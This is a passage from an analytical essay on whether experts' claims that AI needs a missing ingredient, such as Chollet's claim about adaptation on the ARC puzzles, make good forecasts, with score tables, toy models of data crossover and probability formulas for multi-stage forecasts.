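The prerequisite claim is therefore permanently confirmed for perceptrons without hidden layers. But funders were deciding whether neural networks in general were worth funding, which depended on how soon somebody would find a way to train hidden layers. A theorem about machines without hidden layers gave no evidence about that.

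### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet made the other claim, which concerns a set of coloured puzzles, while he was an engineer at Google. No theorem supports it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. A high score on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice can produce it. Chollet built the puzzles, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure that efficiency.

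Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes Chollet's 1,000 hand-designed tasks in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks use no language and assume very little knowledge beyond ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

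In a made-up task of this type, the first example shows a closed green ring on a black background in the left-hand grid and the same ring filled with yellow in the right-hand grid. The second example fills two rings of different sizes in the same way. The test grid contains a large crooked loop and a U-shape that is open at the top. Most people would fill the loop and leave the U alone. A solver using the rule "colour any black cell that has green somewhere to its left and right" would get both examples right but fail the test by filling the U.

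Chollet claimed that a pretrained language model, however large, wouldn't solve ARC unless it could adapt to each puzzle while working on it. He gave his reasons in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, a non-profit he co-founded that year to run competitions on the puzzles. In his view, a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human writing, and a prompt makes it fetch one and apply it. This works for tasks that resemble the training data, but a new puzzle needs a new program, and the models of the time couldn't assemble one.

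He thought the best remedy was program search guided by a neural network. The network would suggest short programs, and the computer would run each one on the example pairs to see whether it produced the right grids. For the task with the rings, a correct program might mark every black cell that connects to the edge of the grid and colour the other black cells yellow.

In mid-2024, the evidence for Chollet's claim was good. GPT-3 had scored 0% on ARC in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later, although developers had spent far more on data and compute. Programs that tried out combinations of grid operations had scored as much as 50% years earlier. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Chollet accepted that only a test could show whether the next models would solve ARC, but he thought that scaling up language models had reached a plateau. The Decoder reports that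 he later made the same point about GPT-4.5, a much larger model that had barely improved on the puzzles.

### From 5% to 100%

ARC Prize has since added two harder tests, so the original is now called ARC-AGI-1. Most of these scores come from ARC Prize's posts and its *Results* page. The 70.3% comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
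| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts per task | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per task | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| April 2025 | o3 as released | ARC-AGI-2 | about 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | Best frontier model | ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 62.7% |
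| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 100% |

The first jump came from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In the cheaper run it wrote about 335,000 tokens per task and cost $26, and in the expensive one it wrote about 57 million and cost $4,560. Paying a person cost about $5 per task. Chollet took the jump as support for his claim. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote, because the new model was searching for a solution to each puzzle instead of retrieving one. But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so practice may explain part of the score.

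Chollet expected ARC-AGI-2 to cut o3's score to below 30%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3 scored 2.9% and the average person 60%. The drop from 76% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% exaggerates the difference between the tests, because OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one ARC Prize tested in December 2024. Still, adapting at test time was evidently not enough by itself. The best entry in the annual competition scored 24% in December 2025, according to ARC Prize, and GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% by July 2026.

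ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then win without wasting moves. People can solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1% at launch (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize had announced in its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that the games would require "new AI capabilities", including exploration, planning and memory.

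### What the adapted setup adds

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the software around the model determines how much it remembers from one move to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part.

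The adapted setup keeps the model's private reasoning and replaces the record with a summary when the record gets too long. It adds no rules, hints or tools. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later ran an adapted setup itself and got a larger gain with GPT-6 Astra. So some of what models seemed to lack in March was memory that the test setup had removed.

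The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* complicate OpenAI's explanation a little. On the standard setup, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, even with reasoning set to "none". If that setting really switches private reasoning off, there was none to retain, so most of the gain at that level must have come from better handling of the visible record.

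ARC Prize now reports both scores. It defends the standard setup on the grounds that the setup treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. That is a sensible requirement for a benchmark, but the adapted score is usually the better guide for forecasting what a product will do, since companies sell their models with memory switched on.

The gap between the two setups is also the closest thing to an ablation of Chollet's ingredient. Learning a game's rules while playing it is adaptation at test time, and it depends on remembering what one has learned. With most of that memory removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 48 points lower. The standard setup still allows notes, which are a kind of memory, so neither score measures what the models could do without any memory.

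### Was Chollet right?

Experts were mostly right that ARC required an ingredient beyond scaling. No language model that had only been scaled up came near solving it, and the systems that did well worked on each puzzle at length or trained on it. Some of these systems were tiny. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small Transformer that trains from scratch at test time on the puzzles, including the examples from the ones it has to solve. The run took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model beat many large language models on ARC-AGI-1 but scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

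One reason not to call the claim simply confirmed is that developers can train on large numbers of similar puzzles, and Chollet's own definition of intelligence requires discounting skill that comes from experience. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he said that how long it lasted would depend on how much developers targeted it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 95.8% reflects adaptation and how much reflects familiarity.

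The visible part of the adaptation may also be becoming less necessary. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra, when made to answer without writing out any reasoning, did much better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. The researchers had predicted that by 2028 models might be able to do tasks this way that take a person seven minutes. They estimate that Astra can probably do tasks that take 15 to 40 minutes. If this continues, the ingredient will move into the network's ordinary processing, which will do what o3 needed hundreds of thousands of tokens to do. Chollet could reply that the network is still adapting to the puzzle internally. He may be right, but then it is hard to think of a success that would count against his view.

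Program search, Chollet's preferred way of supplying the ingredient, turned out to be optional. ARC Prize gives models no tools on ARC-AGI-2, so GPT-6.2 Astra scored its 95.8% without running any programs. Chollet had already noticed that o3's "programs" were passages of ordinary language that could not be executed, and he worried that o3 might misjudge them on unfamiliar tasks. He also thought such models depended on reasoning labelled by human experts. A month later, DeepSeek weakened that claim by training a model to reason using rewards for correct answers.

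Chollet's idea still seems to help weaker systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that runs a compressed open model on modest hardware. Its agents write programs, test them on the example grids and revise them, much as Chollet had in mind. The entry scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many choices together rather than any one component. GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own maze solvers and planners when ARC Prize let it run code in the games.

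### Being right about the ingredient and wrong about the date

In June 2024, Chollet argued that language models lacked the ability to adapt and that making them bigger wouldn't supply it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September and announced o3's strong results on ARC in December. A forecaster who agreed with Chollet in June might naturally have concluded that models would not do well on ARC for years.

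It would have been a mistake to infer "it will take a long time" from "more of the same won't work". That inference also assumes that nobody is close to supplying the missing ingredient, and there was public evidence against this. Tree of Thoughts had already combined GPT-4 with a search procedure in May 2023. After o3, Chollet himself pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had hinted at similar work in a June 2023 interview. The ingredient also came from within the approach Chollet had thought was stuck, since o3 was a language model with further training. This fits badly with his comment that o3's success "proves that architecture is everything".

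Minsky and Papert's readers had to wait about 17 years for the missing training method to catch on, and Chollet's had to wait about six months. Nothing in either argument distinguishes the two cases. (Musk erred in the other direction about cars without HD maps, by more than five years.)

Even people who had watched this happen with ARC-AGI-1 misjudged the later tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026), a survey, concluded that frontier models degraded sharply on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and that the best approaches combined learned representations with explicit composition and search. Its finding about the scores was out of date within six months. Chollet had expected a frontier model to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and when Astra nearly did so in September, he said progress had been twice as fast as he expected. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera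 previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI.

As a fallback, ARC Prize also guessed before the launch that AI systems might learn to finish the games but would still need many more actions than people do. But Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

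## What the cases share and where they differ

For ten of the twelve prerequisite claims in this table, a later system did roughly the job in question without the ingredient. The exceptions are the theorem about XOR and Chollet's claim about his puzzles. The year counts run from each claim to the first such system.

| Claim | Who held it | Grounds | Years until a bypass | What replaced the ingredient | Outcome |
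|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation takes world knowledge that people write in | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | "The box was in the pen" | About 60 | Training on ordinary text | Relocated |
| XOR takes a hidden layer, or a detector that looks at both inputs | Minsky and Papert, 1969 | A proof | None possible | Nothing | Confirmed |
| Typing out speech takes a native speaker's grasp of language | Pierce, 1969 | Comparison with people | 15, for one speaker who paused between words | Counts of word sequences | Relocated |
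| A chess champion needs general intelligence | Hofstadter, 1979 | How human intelligence works | 18 | Fast search and hand-written scoring | Dropped |
| Strong chess takes search during the game | Engine builders after 1997 | Every top program searched | 27 | Training on the results of search | Optional, but the best programs still search |
| Recognising objects takes hand-built features | Most vision researchers, around 2010 | Neural networks lost on small datasets | 2 | Learned filters | Relocated |
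| Winograd's sentence pairs take common sense | Levesque, 2011 | Word associations score only 50% | 8 | Training on text and similar puzzles | Unclear, since some items gave hints |
| Recognising objects takes built-in knowledge, such as convolution | Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | Even ImageNet seemed too small | 8 | 303 million photos | Partly relocated, otherwise optional |
| Driverless taxis need HD maps | Axios headline, 2021 | Nearly every developer used them | Over 4 | Learned recognition of lanes | Optional, open at Waymo's level of safety |
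| Reliable mathematics takes a symbolic module | Marcus, 2022 | Networks failed at arithmetic | 3 | Learned weights | Relocated, except for formal certificates |
| Language models need an added search to reason well | Many researchers, 2023 | GPT-4 failed at number puzzles | Under 2 | Training on final answers | Partly relocated, otherwise optional |
| ARC takes adaptation to each puzzle | Chollet, 2024 | Larger models barely improved | No clear bypass | Nothing | Mostly confirmed |

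The counts of years are rough because most of these experts made their claims more than once. Marcus's count would be 24 years if it started from his 2001 book and 1 year if it started from his July 2024 essay.

Only the claim about general intelligence in chess is plainly dropped. In most of the other rows, something still performs the ingredient's function, so the expert had correctly identified a hard part of the task. Claims that named a function also held up better than claims that named a component to perform it. For example, Chollet's claim about adaptation held up, but program search, his preferred component, turned out to be optional. But when a claim names only a function, almost any success can count as having performed it.

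### Mistakes that recur

The most common mistake was to assume that the best-known method was the only one that could work. After 1997 every strong chess engine used search, and by 2021 nearly every developer of self-driving cars used HD maps. A method that many competent groups choose is usually a good one. But companies copy each other and hire each other's engineers, so twenty companies using maps may reflect only two or three independent decisions.

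Experts also infer what a task requires from how people do it, as Hofstadter and Pierce did. Bar-Hillel and many vision researchers assumed that if a task requires knowledge, somebody has to put that knowledge into the system.

The remaining mistake is judging at today's data and compute, and it takes a little arithmetic to see how reasonable it can look.

### A small model of the crossover

Suppose two systems do the same job. One has built-in knowledge, and after *n* units of data its error rate is

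0.10 + 0.5/√*n*

The other has to learn everything, and its error rate is

0.02 + 2/√*n*

The first number in each formula is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It is higher for the built-in system because, in this example, some of what its designers put in is slightly wrong. The second part is the error from having too little data, and it is four times as large for the learned system.

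| Units of data | Error with built-in knowledge | Error when learned |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 352 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.04 |

The errors are equal when 0.08 = 1.5/√*n*, which gives √*n* = 18.75 and *n* ≈ 352. An expert who measures at *n* = 100 finds that the learned system makes nearly 50% more errors. That is correct at *n* = 100, but she would be badly wrong to extrapolate it to *n* = 10,000, where the learned system makes well under half as many.

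With the results at *n* = 25 as well, and knowing that both curves had this shape, she could have calculated the crossover point before anyone reached it. But small chance differences in the results would change the answer a lot. If the learned system's error at *n* = 100 had happened to be 0.24 instead of 0.22, the same method would have put the crossover at about 1,060. At 0.26, the fitted curves would never cross, and she could honestly report that more data wouldn't help.

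A bypass can also come before the crossover. If the stated level is 0.15, which the built-in system achieves today, the learned system reaches it at about *n* = 237, when it is still worse than the built-in system.

Experiments with the Vision Transformer put the crossover somewhere between 9 and 90 million photos. For chess there is only a guess from Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, who suspects that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997 but admits that he has no evidence for this.

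When built-in knowledge is exactly right, there may be no crossover. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid, are nearly hopeless unless the network has the symmetries of the physics built in. In the model, this amounts to lowering the built-in system's 0.10 to 0.02. That system then performs better at every *n*, although its lead shrinks from 0.15 at *n* = 100 to 0.015 at *n* = 10,000.

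### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known general account of these reversals. Sutton argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin. Researchers build in human knowledge because the available compute seems fixed over the few years a project lasts. This helps at first, but then progress flattens, compute gets much cheaper, and a method that can use the extra compute overtakes the earlier one. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, and recommends building in only the means of finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. In terms of the small model, he thinks the learned system nearly always has the lower floor and *n* keeps growing.

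His four examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He was, if anything, too cautious about vision. He wrote that modern networks kept only convolution and a few invariances, and the following year the Vision Transformer removed most of the convolution.

Sutton somewhat simplifies the other examples. He presents Deep Blue as a defeat for people who relied on chess knowledge, but Nielsen points out that Deep Blue scored positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for its file when its own pawn blocked the file but could capture something. Deep Blue's designers thought this feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Sutton also says that statistical methods won the Pentagon's speech competition in the 1970s, but their clear victory came later, at IBM.

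The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He mainly objected that the human work had moved, not disappeared. Somebody still has to design the network, assemble the training set and choose the labels, and he called it "sleight of hand" to leave that out. He wanted people to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. He wrote that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

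This seems largely right as an account of where the work went, and the "relocated" rows in the table support it. But the relocated work can take far fewer resources. One of Brooks's examples has also held up poorly. He thought that making a network learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture would multiply the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. The Vision Transformer had to learn the layout of an image and still took less compute to pretrain than its convolutional rivals, though it needed a huge number of photos. Brooks also argued that something must be missing from these systems because people learn from a handful of examples. They may well be missing something needed to learn as efficiently as people do, but they can still recognise objects.

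Later critics have taken up the point about data. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that a chess program can easily generate as many games as it needs, while people had to write every good sentence a language model learns from. On this view, scaling made the field more dependent on human knowledge, and choosing training text to raise particular benchmark scores is similar to the old practice of writing rules by hand. Sutton has since called it an open question whether language models fit his lesson. Trask's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* argues against Sutton that a system that learned everything from scratch would need vastly more compute than one that inherits what people already know.

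Nielsen's complaint is the most damaging for anyone who wants a date, because "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and the best system in the meantime may well be a hybrid. The date also depends on how fast compute grows, which depends partly on spending. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* suggests that people underestimated AI's progress partly because they underestimated how much investors would spend on it.

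### Where the lesson runs out

Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, observes that all of Sutton's fields have goals that are easy to measure. A chess game has a winner, and a transcript can be checked against the recording. Much the same is true of nearly every row in the table. By contrast, a company that wanted an AI to run its complaints department would have trouble defining a good year, let alone scoring a million attempts at one. The cases are therefore weak evidence about tasks where feedback is hard to get.

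Driving comes closest to such a task. Video of people driving is easy to collect, but serious crashes, the outcome that matters most, are so rare that a developer needs millions of miles of driving to measure their rate. That may be partly why Tesla's driverless taxis arrived more than five years after the date Musk had predicted.

Breunig also doubts that more compute is always the best way forward. His example is Stockfish, whose developers trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's, put it inside their existing search program and beat Leela. The example is good, but less decisive than it was in 2025, because engines with newer Leela networks have since beaten Stockfish in several tournaments.

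Another limit comes from requirements that have nothing to do with average performance. Waymo agrees with Sutton on many points. It has moved to fewer, larger models and wants to learn what matters in a scene from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". But it also runs a separate safety system that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo calls this layer non-negotiable, arguing that people can't easily see how a single end-to-end network reaches its decisions.

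If two cars crash equally often but only one has a layer built to prevent certain actions, a benchmark would rate them the same, though the operator of the car with the layer can name some of the things it is built never to do. Whether a taxi needs the layer is for the operator, the regulator and the passengers to decide, and a driving score can't settle it. Similarly, a mathematician may insist on a proof that Lean has accepted, whatever a system's benchmark score.

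### Why the table can't give a base rate

In ten of the twelve cases, a system bypassed the ingredient that experts had called necessary. That doesn't mean five in six such claims fail, because people remember famous experts who were wrong and rarely write about claims that held up. For example, people don't write retrospectives about an engineer who said that a pocket calculator needs exact rules of arithmetic, but that claim has held up. As Nielsen notes, nobody builds calculators with deep learning.

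Nobody knows how much more likely a reversal is to be recorded than a confirmation, and the estimated failure rate depends on that ratio. Suppose the record contains ten reversals and two confirmations. If reversals were ten times as likely to be recorded, only about one claim in three would fail. If they were three times as likely, about five in eight would fail.

Lists of failed claims are almost never representative samples. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, an essay from June 2025, gives examples from 60 years of claims about the limits of neural networks, starting with perceptrons. The writer compiled them from memory while arguing against a new claim of the same kind, which is reasonable in an essay but makes them a poor sample.

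People also tend to misreport experts' famous claims. Open Philanthropy (2016) tracked down many early AI predictions in their original context and found that accounts of the best-known ones often exaggerate the hype. People can distort pessimistic claims too, since they tend to drop the qualifications when repeating them.

Bypasses of recent claims are bound to be quick ones, because a claim from 2021 that will be bypassed in 2040 can't appear in the table as a bypass yet. So the fact that the table's bypassed claims from 2021 onwards were all bypassed within five years doesn't show that bypasses are speeding up.

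### How to sample claims fairly

A fair study would draw claims at random from a source that nobody picked for its outcomes, such as every paper at one conference in one year. Readers who didn't know what happened next would write down the ingredient, the capability, the level and the set of systems each claim covers. Every claim would get the same length of time, perhaps ten years, before anyone scored it. Claims that nobody had tried to refute would need their own category. If 30% of such claims fail, a random sample of 100 would usually give an estimate within nine percentage points of that, while a sample of twelve could easily be off by 25.

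Nobody seems to have measured how often claims about prerequisites turn out to be false, but several studies have done parts of the work. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) randomly sampled 200 papers a year from the main computer vision conference from 2005 to 2024 and had language models score how well each abstract fitted Sutton's essay. From about 2015, the better-fitting papers also tended to get more citations. These results show what the field adopted and admired, but not how many of its claims about necessity were false.

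Studies of predicted dates are more common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. But according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the data contain many duplicates, and the analysis probably mistook a column marking predictions that rested on expert authority for one marking predictions made by experts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* examines five cases, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, and finds experts generally overconfident. It chose the cases because they were famous, so they don't show how common the errors are.

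Success rates for technology forecasts outside AI vary too much for any single figure to apply to AI. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reviews earlier attempts to score such forecasts. In one, 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-term forecasts. In another, forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% right on computers and communication, but less than half right in every other field.

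The best source for a sample may be the collection of 18,574 papers identified in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). The papers were published since 2022 and test language models on applied work such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time of testing, and about 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't check whether any of those conclusions were wrong. Someone could take a random few hundred of the negative conclusions and rerun the tests on current models.

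Researchers seldom repeat their tests on successor models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that the median model in 1,845 comparative studies was 474 days old at publication. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) picked 40 recent papers by hand and found that only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

A fair study would have to separate limitations that a new system bypassed from those that came from ambiguous test questions. In 2024 researchers at Apple reported that adding a single irrelevant remark to school maths problems cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%, and they took this as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found a similar drop with new questions, written because Apple hadn't released the originals. The 2026 team then had another model remove every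 question whose added remark a sensible person might have taken into account, which left 117 of 945. On those, the drop almost disappeared for GPT-4o and for two newer models. The two models they tried as judges often disagreed about which remarks were irrelevant, but the result held with either one. If the team is right, the limitation Apple reported came largely from ambiguous questions.

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to set the questions before the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 38 of the 172 questions have now come due. Forecasters underestimated AI progress. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave it 2.3%. Forecasters overestimated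 progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The AI questions were about what systems would achieve, not what they would need, but the same procedure would work for prerequisite claims. Somebody would have to write down fifty current claims, each with a capability level and a date, and check them when the dates arrive.

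## How to weigh a missing-prerequisite argument in a forecast

Until somebody collects a fair record of prerequisite claims, a forecaster has to judge each one on its own evidence. The argument usually goes like this:

1. The capability needs X.
2. X is far off.
3. So the capability is far off.

In most of the cases so far, the first premise failed. The experts had good evidence that existing systems needed the ingredient, but a forecast with a deadline assumes that every system anyone might build before then will need it too. With Chollet's puzzles, the second premise failed, because OpenAI was about to supply the ingredient.

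Even if a supposedly required ingredient turns out to be unnecessary, the capability may still be years away, because whatever replaces the ingredient may take that long to build. Tesla's late driverless taxis are an example.

### A formula for one missing ingredient

Suppose the deadline is five years away. Let *q* be the probability that the capability really needs X, so that there is no way round it to find. Let *h* be the chance, in any one year, that somebody builds a system that bypasses X, if a way round does exist. The chance of seeing the capability within five years is then

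*q* × P(X within five years) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)^5)

The first part covers the case where everyone has to wait for X. In the second part, (1 − *h*)^5 is the chance of no bypass in five years, so 1 − (1 − *h*)^5 is the chance of at least one.

Say X has a 5% chance of arriving in time and *h* is 15%. Since 0.85^5 is about 0.44, a bypass that is possible has a 56% chance of happening within five years. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the capability needs X should then say

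0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.56 ≈ 10%

If the forecaster is only 60% sure that X is required, her forecast should be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.56, or about 25%. If she were certain, it would be 5%. Even if she is 90% sure, it should be about 10%, and more than half of that comes from the 10% chance that she is wrong about X.

The value of *h* is the hardest to defend. In the ten historical cases where somebody bypassed the ingredient, the median wait was about eight years, which corresponds to a yearly chance of roughly 8%. This is a poor estimate because those cases are a biased sample, but it is a starting point.

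| Yearly chance of a bypass, if one is possible | Forecast if 90% sure X is needed | Forecast if 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 17% |
| 15% | 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 13% | 36% |

The confident forecaster's estimate depends mainly on the chance that X arrives and hardly at all on *h*. Raising that chance from 5% to 50% raises her forecast from 10% to 51%. Someone who agreed with Chollet in June 2024 was in this position, and would have done well to find out who was working on adaptation. The less confident forecaster should also ask who is trying to achieve the capability without X.

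The formula simplifies several things:

- It assumes that the capability arrives as soon as X does. If other pieces are missing too, the first part is too high.
- It ignores the possibility that X arrives and helps even though it wasn't strictly necessary, which makes the second part slightly too low.
- It keeps *h* constant, although a learned system that is still short of its crossover point has little chance this year and a much better one later. If the yearly chances were 2%, 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%, the five-year total would be 61%, close to the 56% above. But the chance of a bypass in the first two years would be 7% instead of 28%, so two years of failure would tell a forecaster very little.
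- It treats *q* as fixed, when it should rise as attempts fail. Suppose she starts at 60% and five years pass with neither X nor a bypass. That had a 95% chance of happening if the capability needs X and a 44% chance if it doesn't, so she should now be about 76% sure. This only works if people were seriously trying.

### Several missing ingredients

Forecasts about very broad capabilities often list several missing pieces. If a capability needs three pieces, and each independently has a 50% chance of arriving in time, the chance that all three do is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

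Now give each piece a 30% chance of being unnecessary. It holds things up only if it is both necessary and late, so each factor becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the product becomes about 27%. With ten pieces instead of three, the same modest doubt raises the forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. (This is a bit generous, because it treats an unnecessary piece as no obstacle at all, when somebody still has to build the system that manages without it.)

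Whether the pieces arrive independently matters about as much. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go well, giving each piece an 80% chance of arriving, or badly, giving each a 20% chance. Each piece has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all three is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. Multiplying three 50% figures gives 12.5%, about half the correct answer, even though each 50% is right.

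The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016. His example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Silver gave Trump no more than a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures, he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his odds on prediction markets were 74%.

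Yudkowsky didn't object to a low starting probability, which he thought might have been reasonable. He objected to the way Silver got there, and he listed three things that go wrong with the method:

- People multiply the wrong probabilities. The chance at stage five should be the chance *given that Trump has already won the first four*, and in a world where that has happened he is a much stronger candidate than he seemed. Even people who know this rule find it hard to move their estimates far enough, because imagining a surprise changes one's mind less than living through it.
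- They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome, so that it doesn't need every listed stage.
- They avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. If nobody likes to go above 80% for any stage, a long enough list will make anything look impossible, and a sceptic has a motive to lengthen the list.

The three-piece example shows the first error. Once the first piece has arrived, good times for research are more likely, so the chance of the second rises from 50% to 68%. Once both have arrived, the chance of the third is 76%. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives the correct 26%. Prerequisite lists for AI are especially prone to the second error, since every bypass in the historical cases was a route missing from the list.

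Yudkowsky also called a blog post by Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps and got a low chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had conditioned his probabilities on the earlier steps, and that he had looked for other routes and found none worth counting. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the probability had exceeded a threshold he set beforehand. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row.

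His main defence was that some outcomes do require every step. Businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the rates at each step. If 20% of visitors to a website put something in the basket and half of those go on to pay, 10% of visitors buy something. It's a good example, but the shop has counted thousands of visitors at each step and measured the rate among those who got that far. A forecaster listing what AI lacks has usually guessed all the rates, and has also guessed that each step is required.

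*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten conditional probabilities to get 0.4%. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The two steps about software multiply to 24%. The three about cheap computing, robots and the production of chips and power multiply to 4.4%. The last five, about avoiding delays from regulation, deliberate caution, war, pandemics and depressions, multiply to 38%.

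They concede that multiplying ten numbers is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they checked for alternative routes and proper conditioning. They did raise some estimates on the assumption that earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, they assumed a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today.

How much would doubts about necessity change their answer? Less than one might expect, because several of their steps are really parts of the target. The definition itself says "human cost or less", so cheap computing can't be unnecessary, and work that needs hands probably requires robots. The steps most open to doubt are finding a way for AI to learn faster than people (40%) and scaling up chip and power production enormously (46%). If each had a 30% chance of being unnecessary, the total would only rise to about 0.8%. The real dispute is over the 16% they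 give to cheap enough computing, and over whether ten cautious guesses are each a little too low. If every one of the ten should have been 1.3 times as high, the product would be nearly fourteen times as high. (For some steps that isn't possible, since 1.3 times 95% is more than certainty.)

### When the present ingredients aren't enough

Experts can just as easily assume that nothing is missing. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had won the ImageNet contest four years earlier, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten years.

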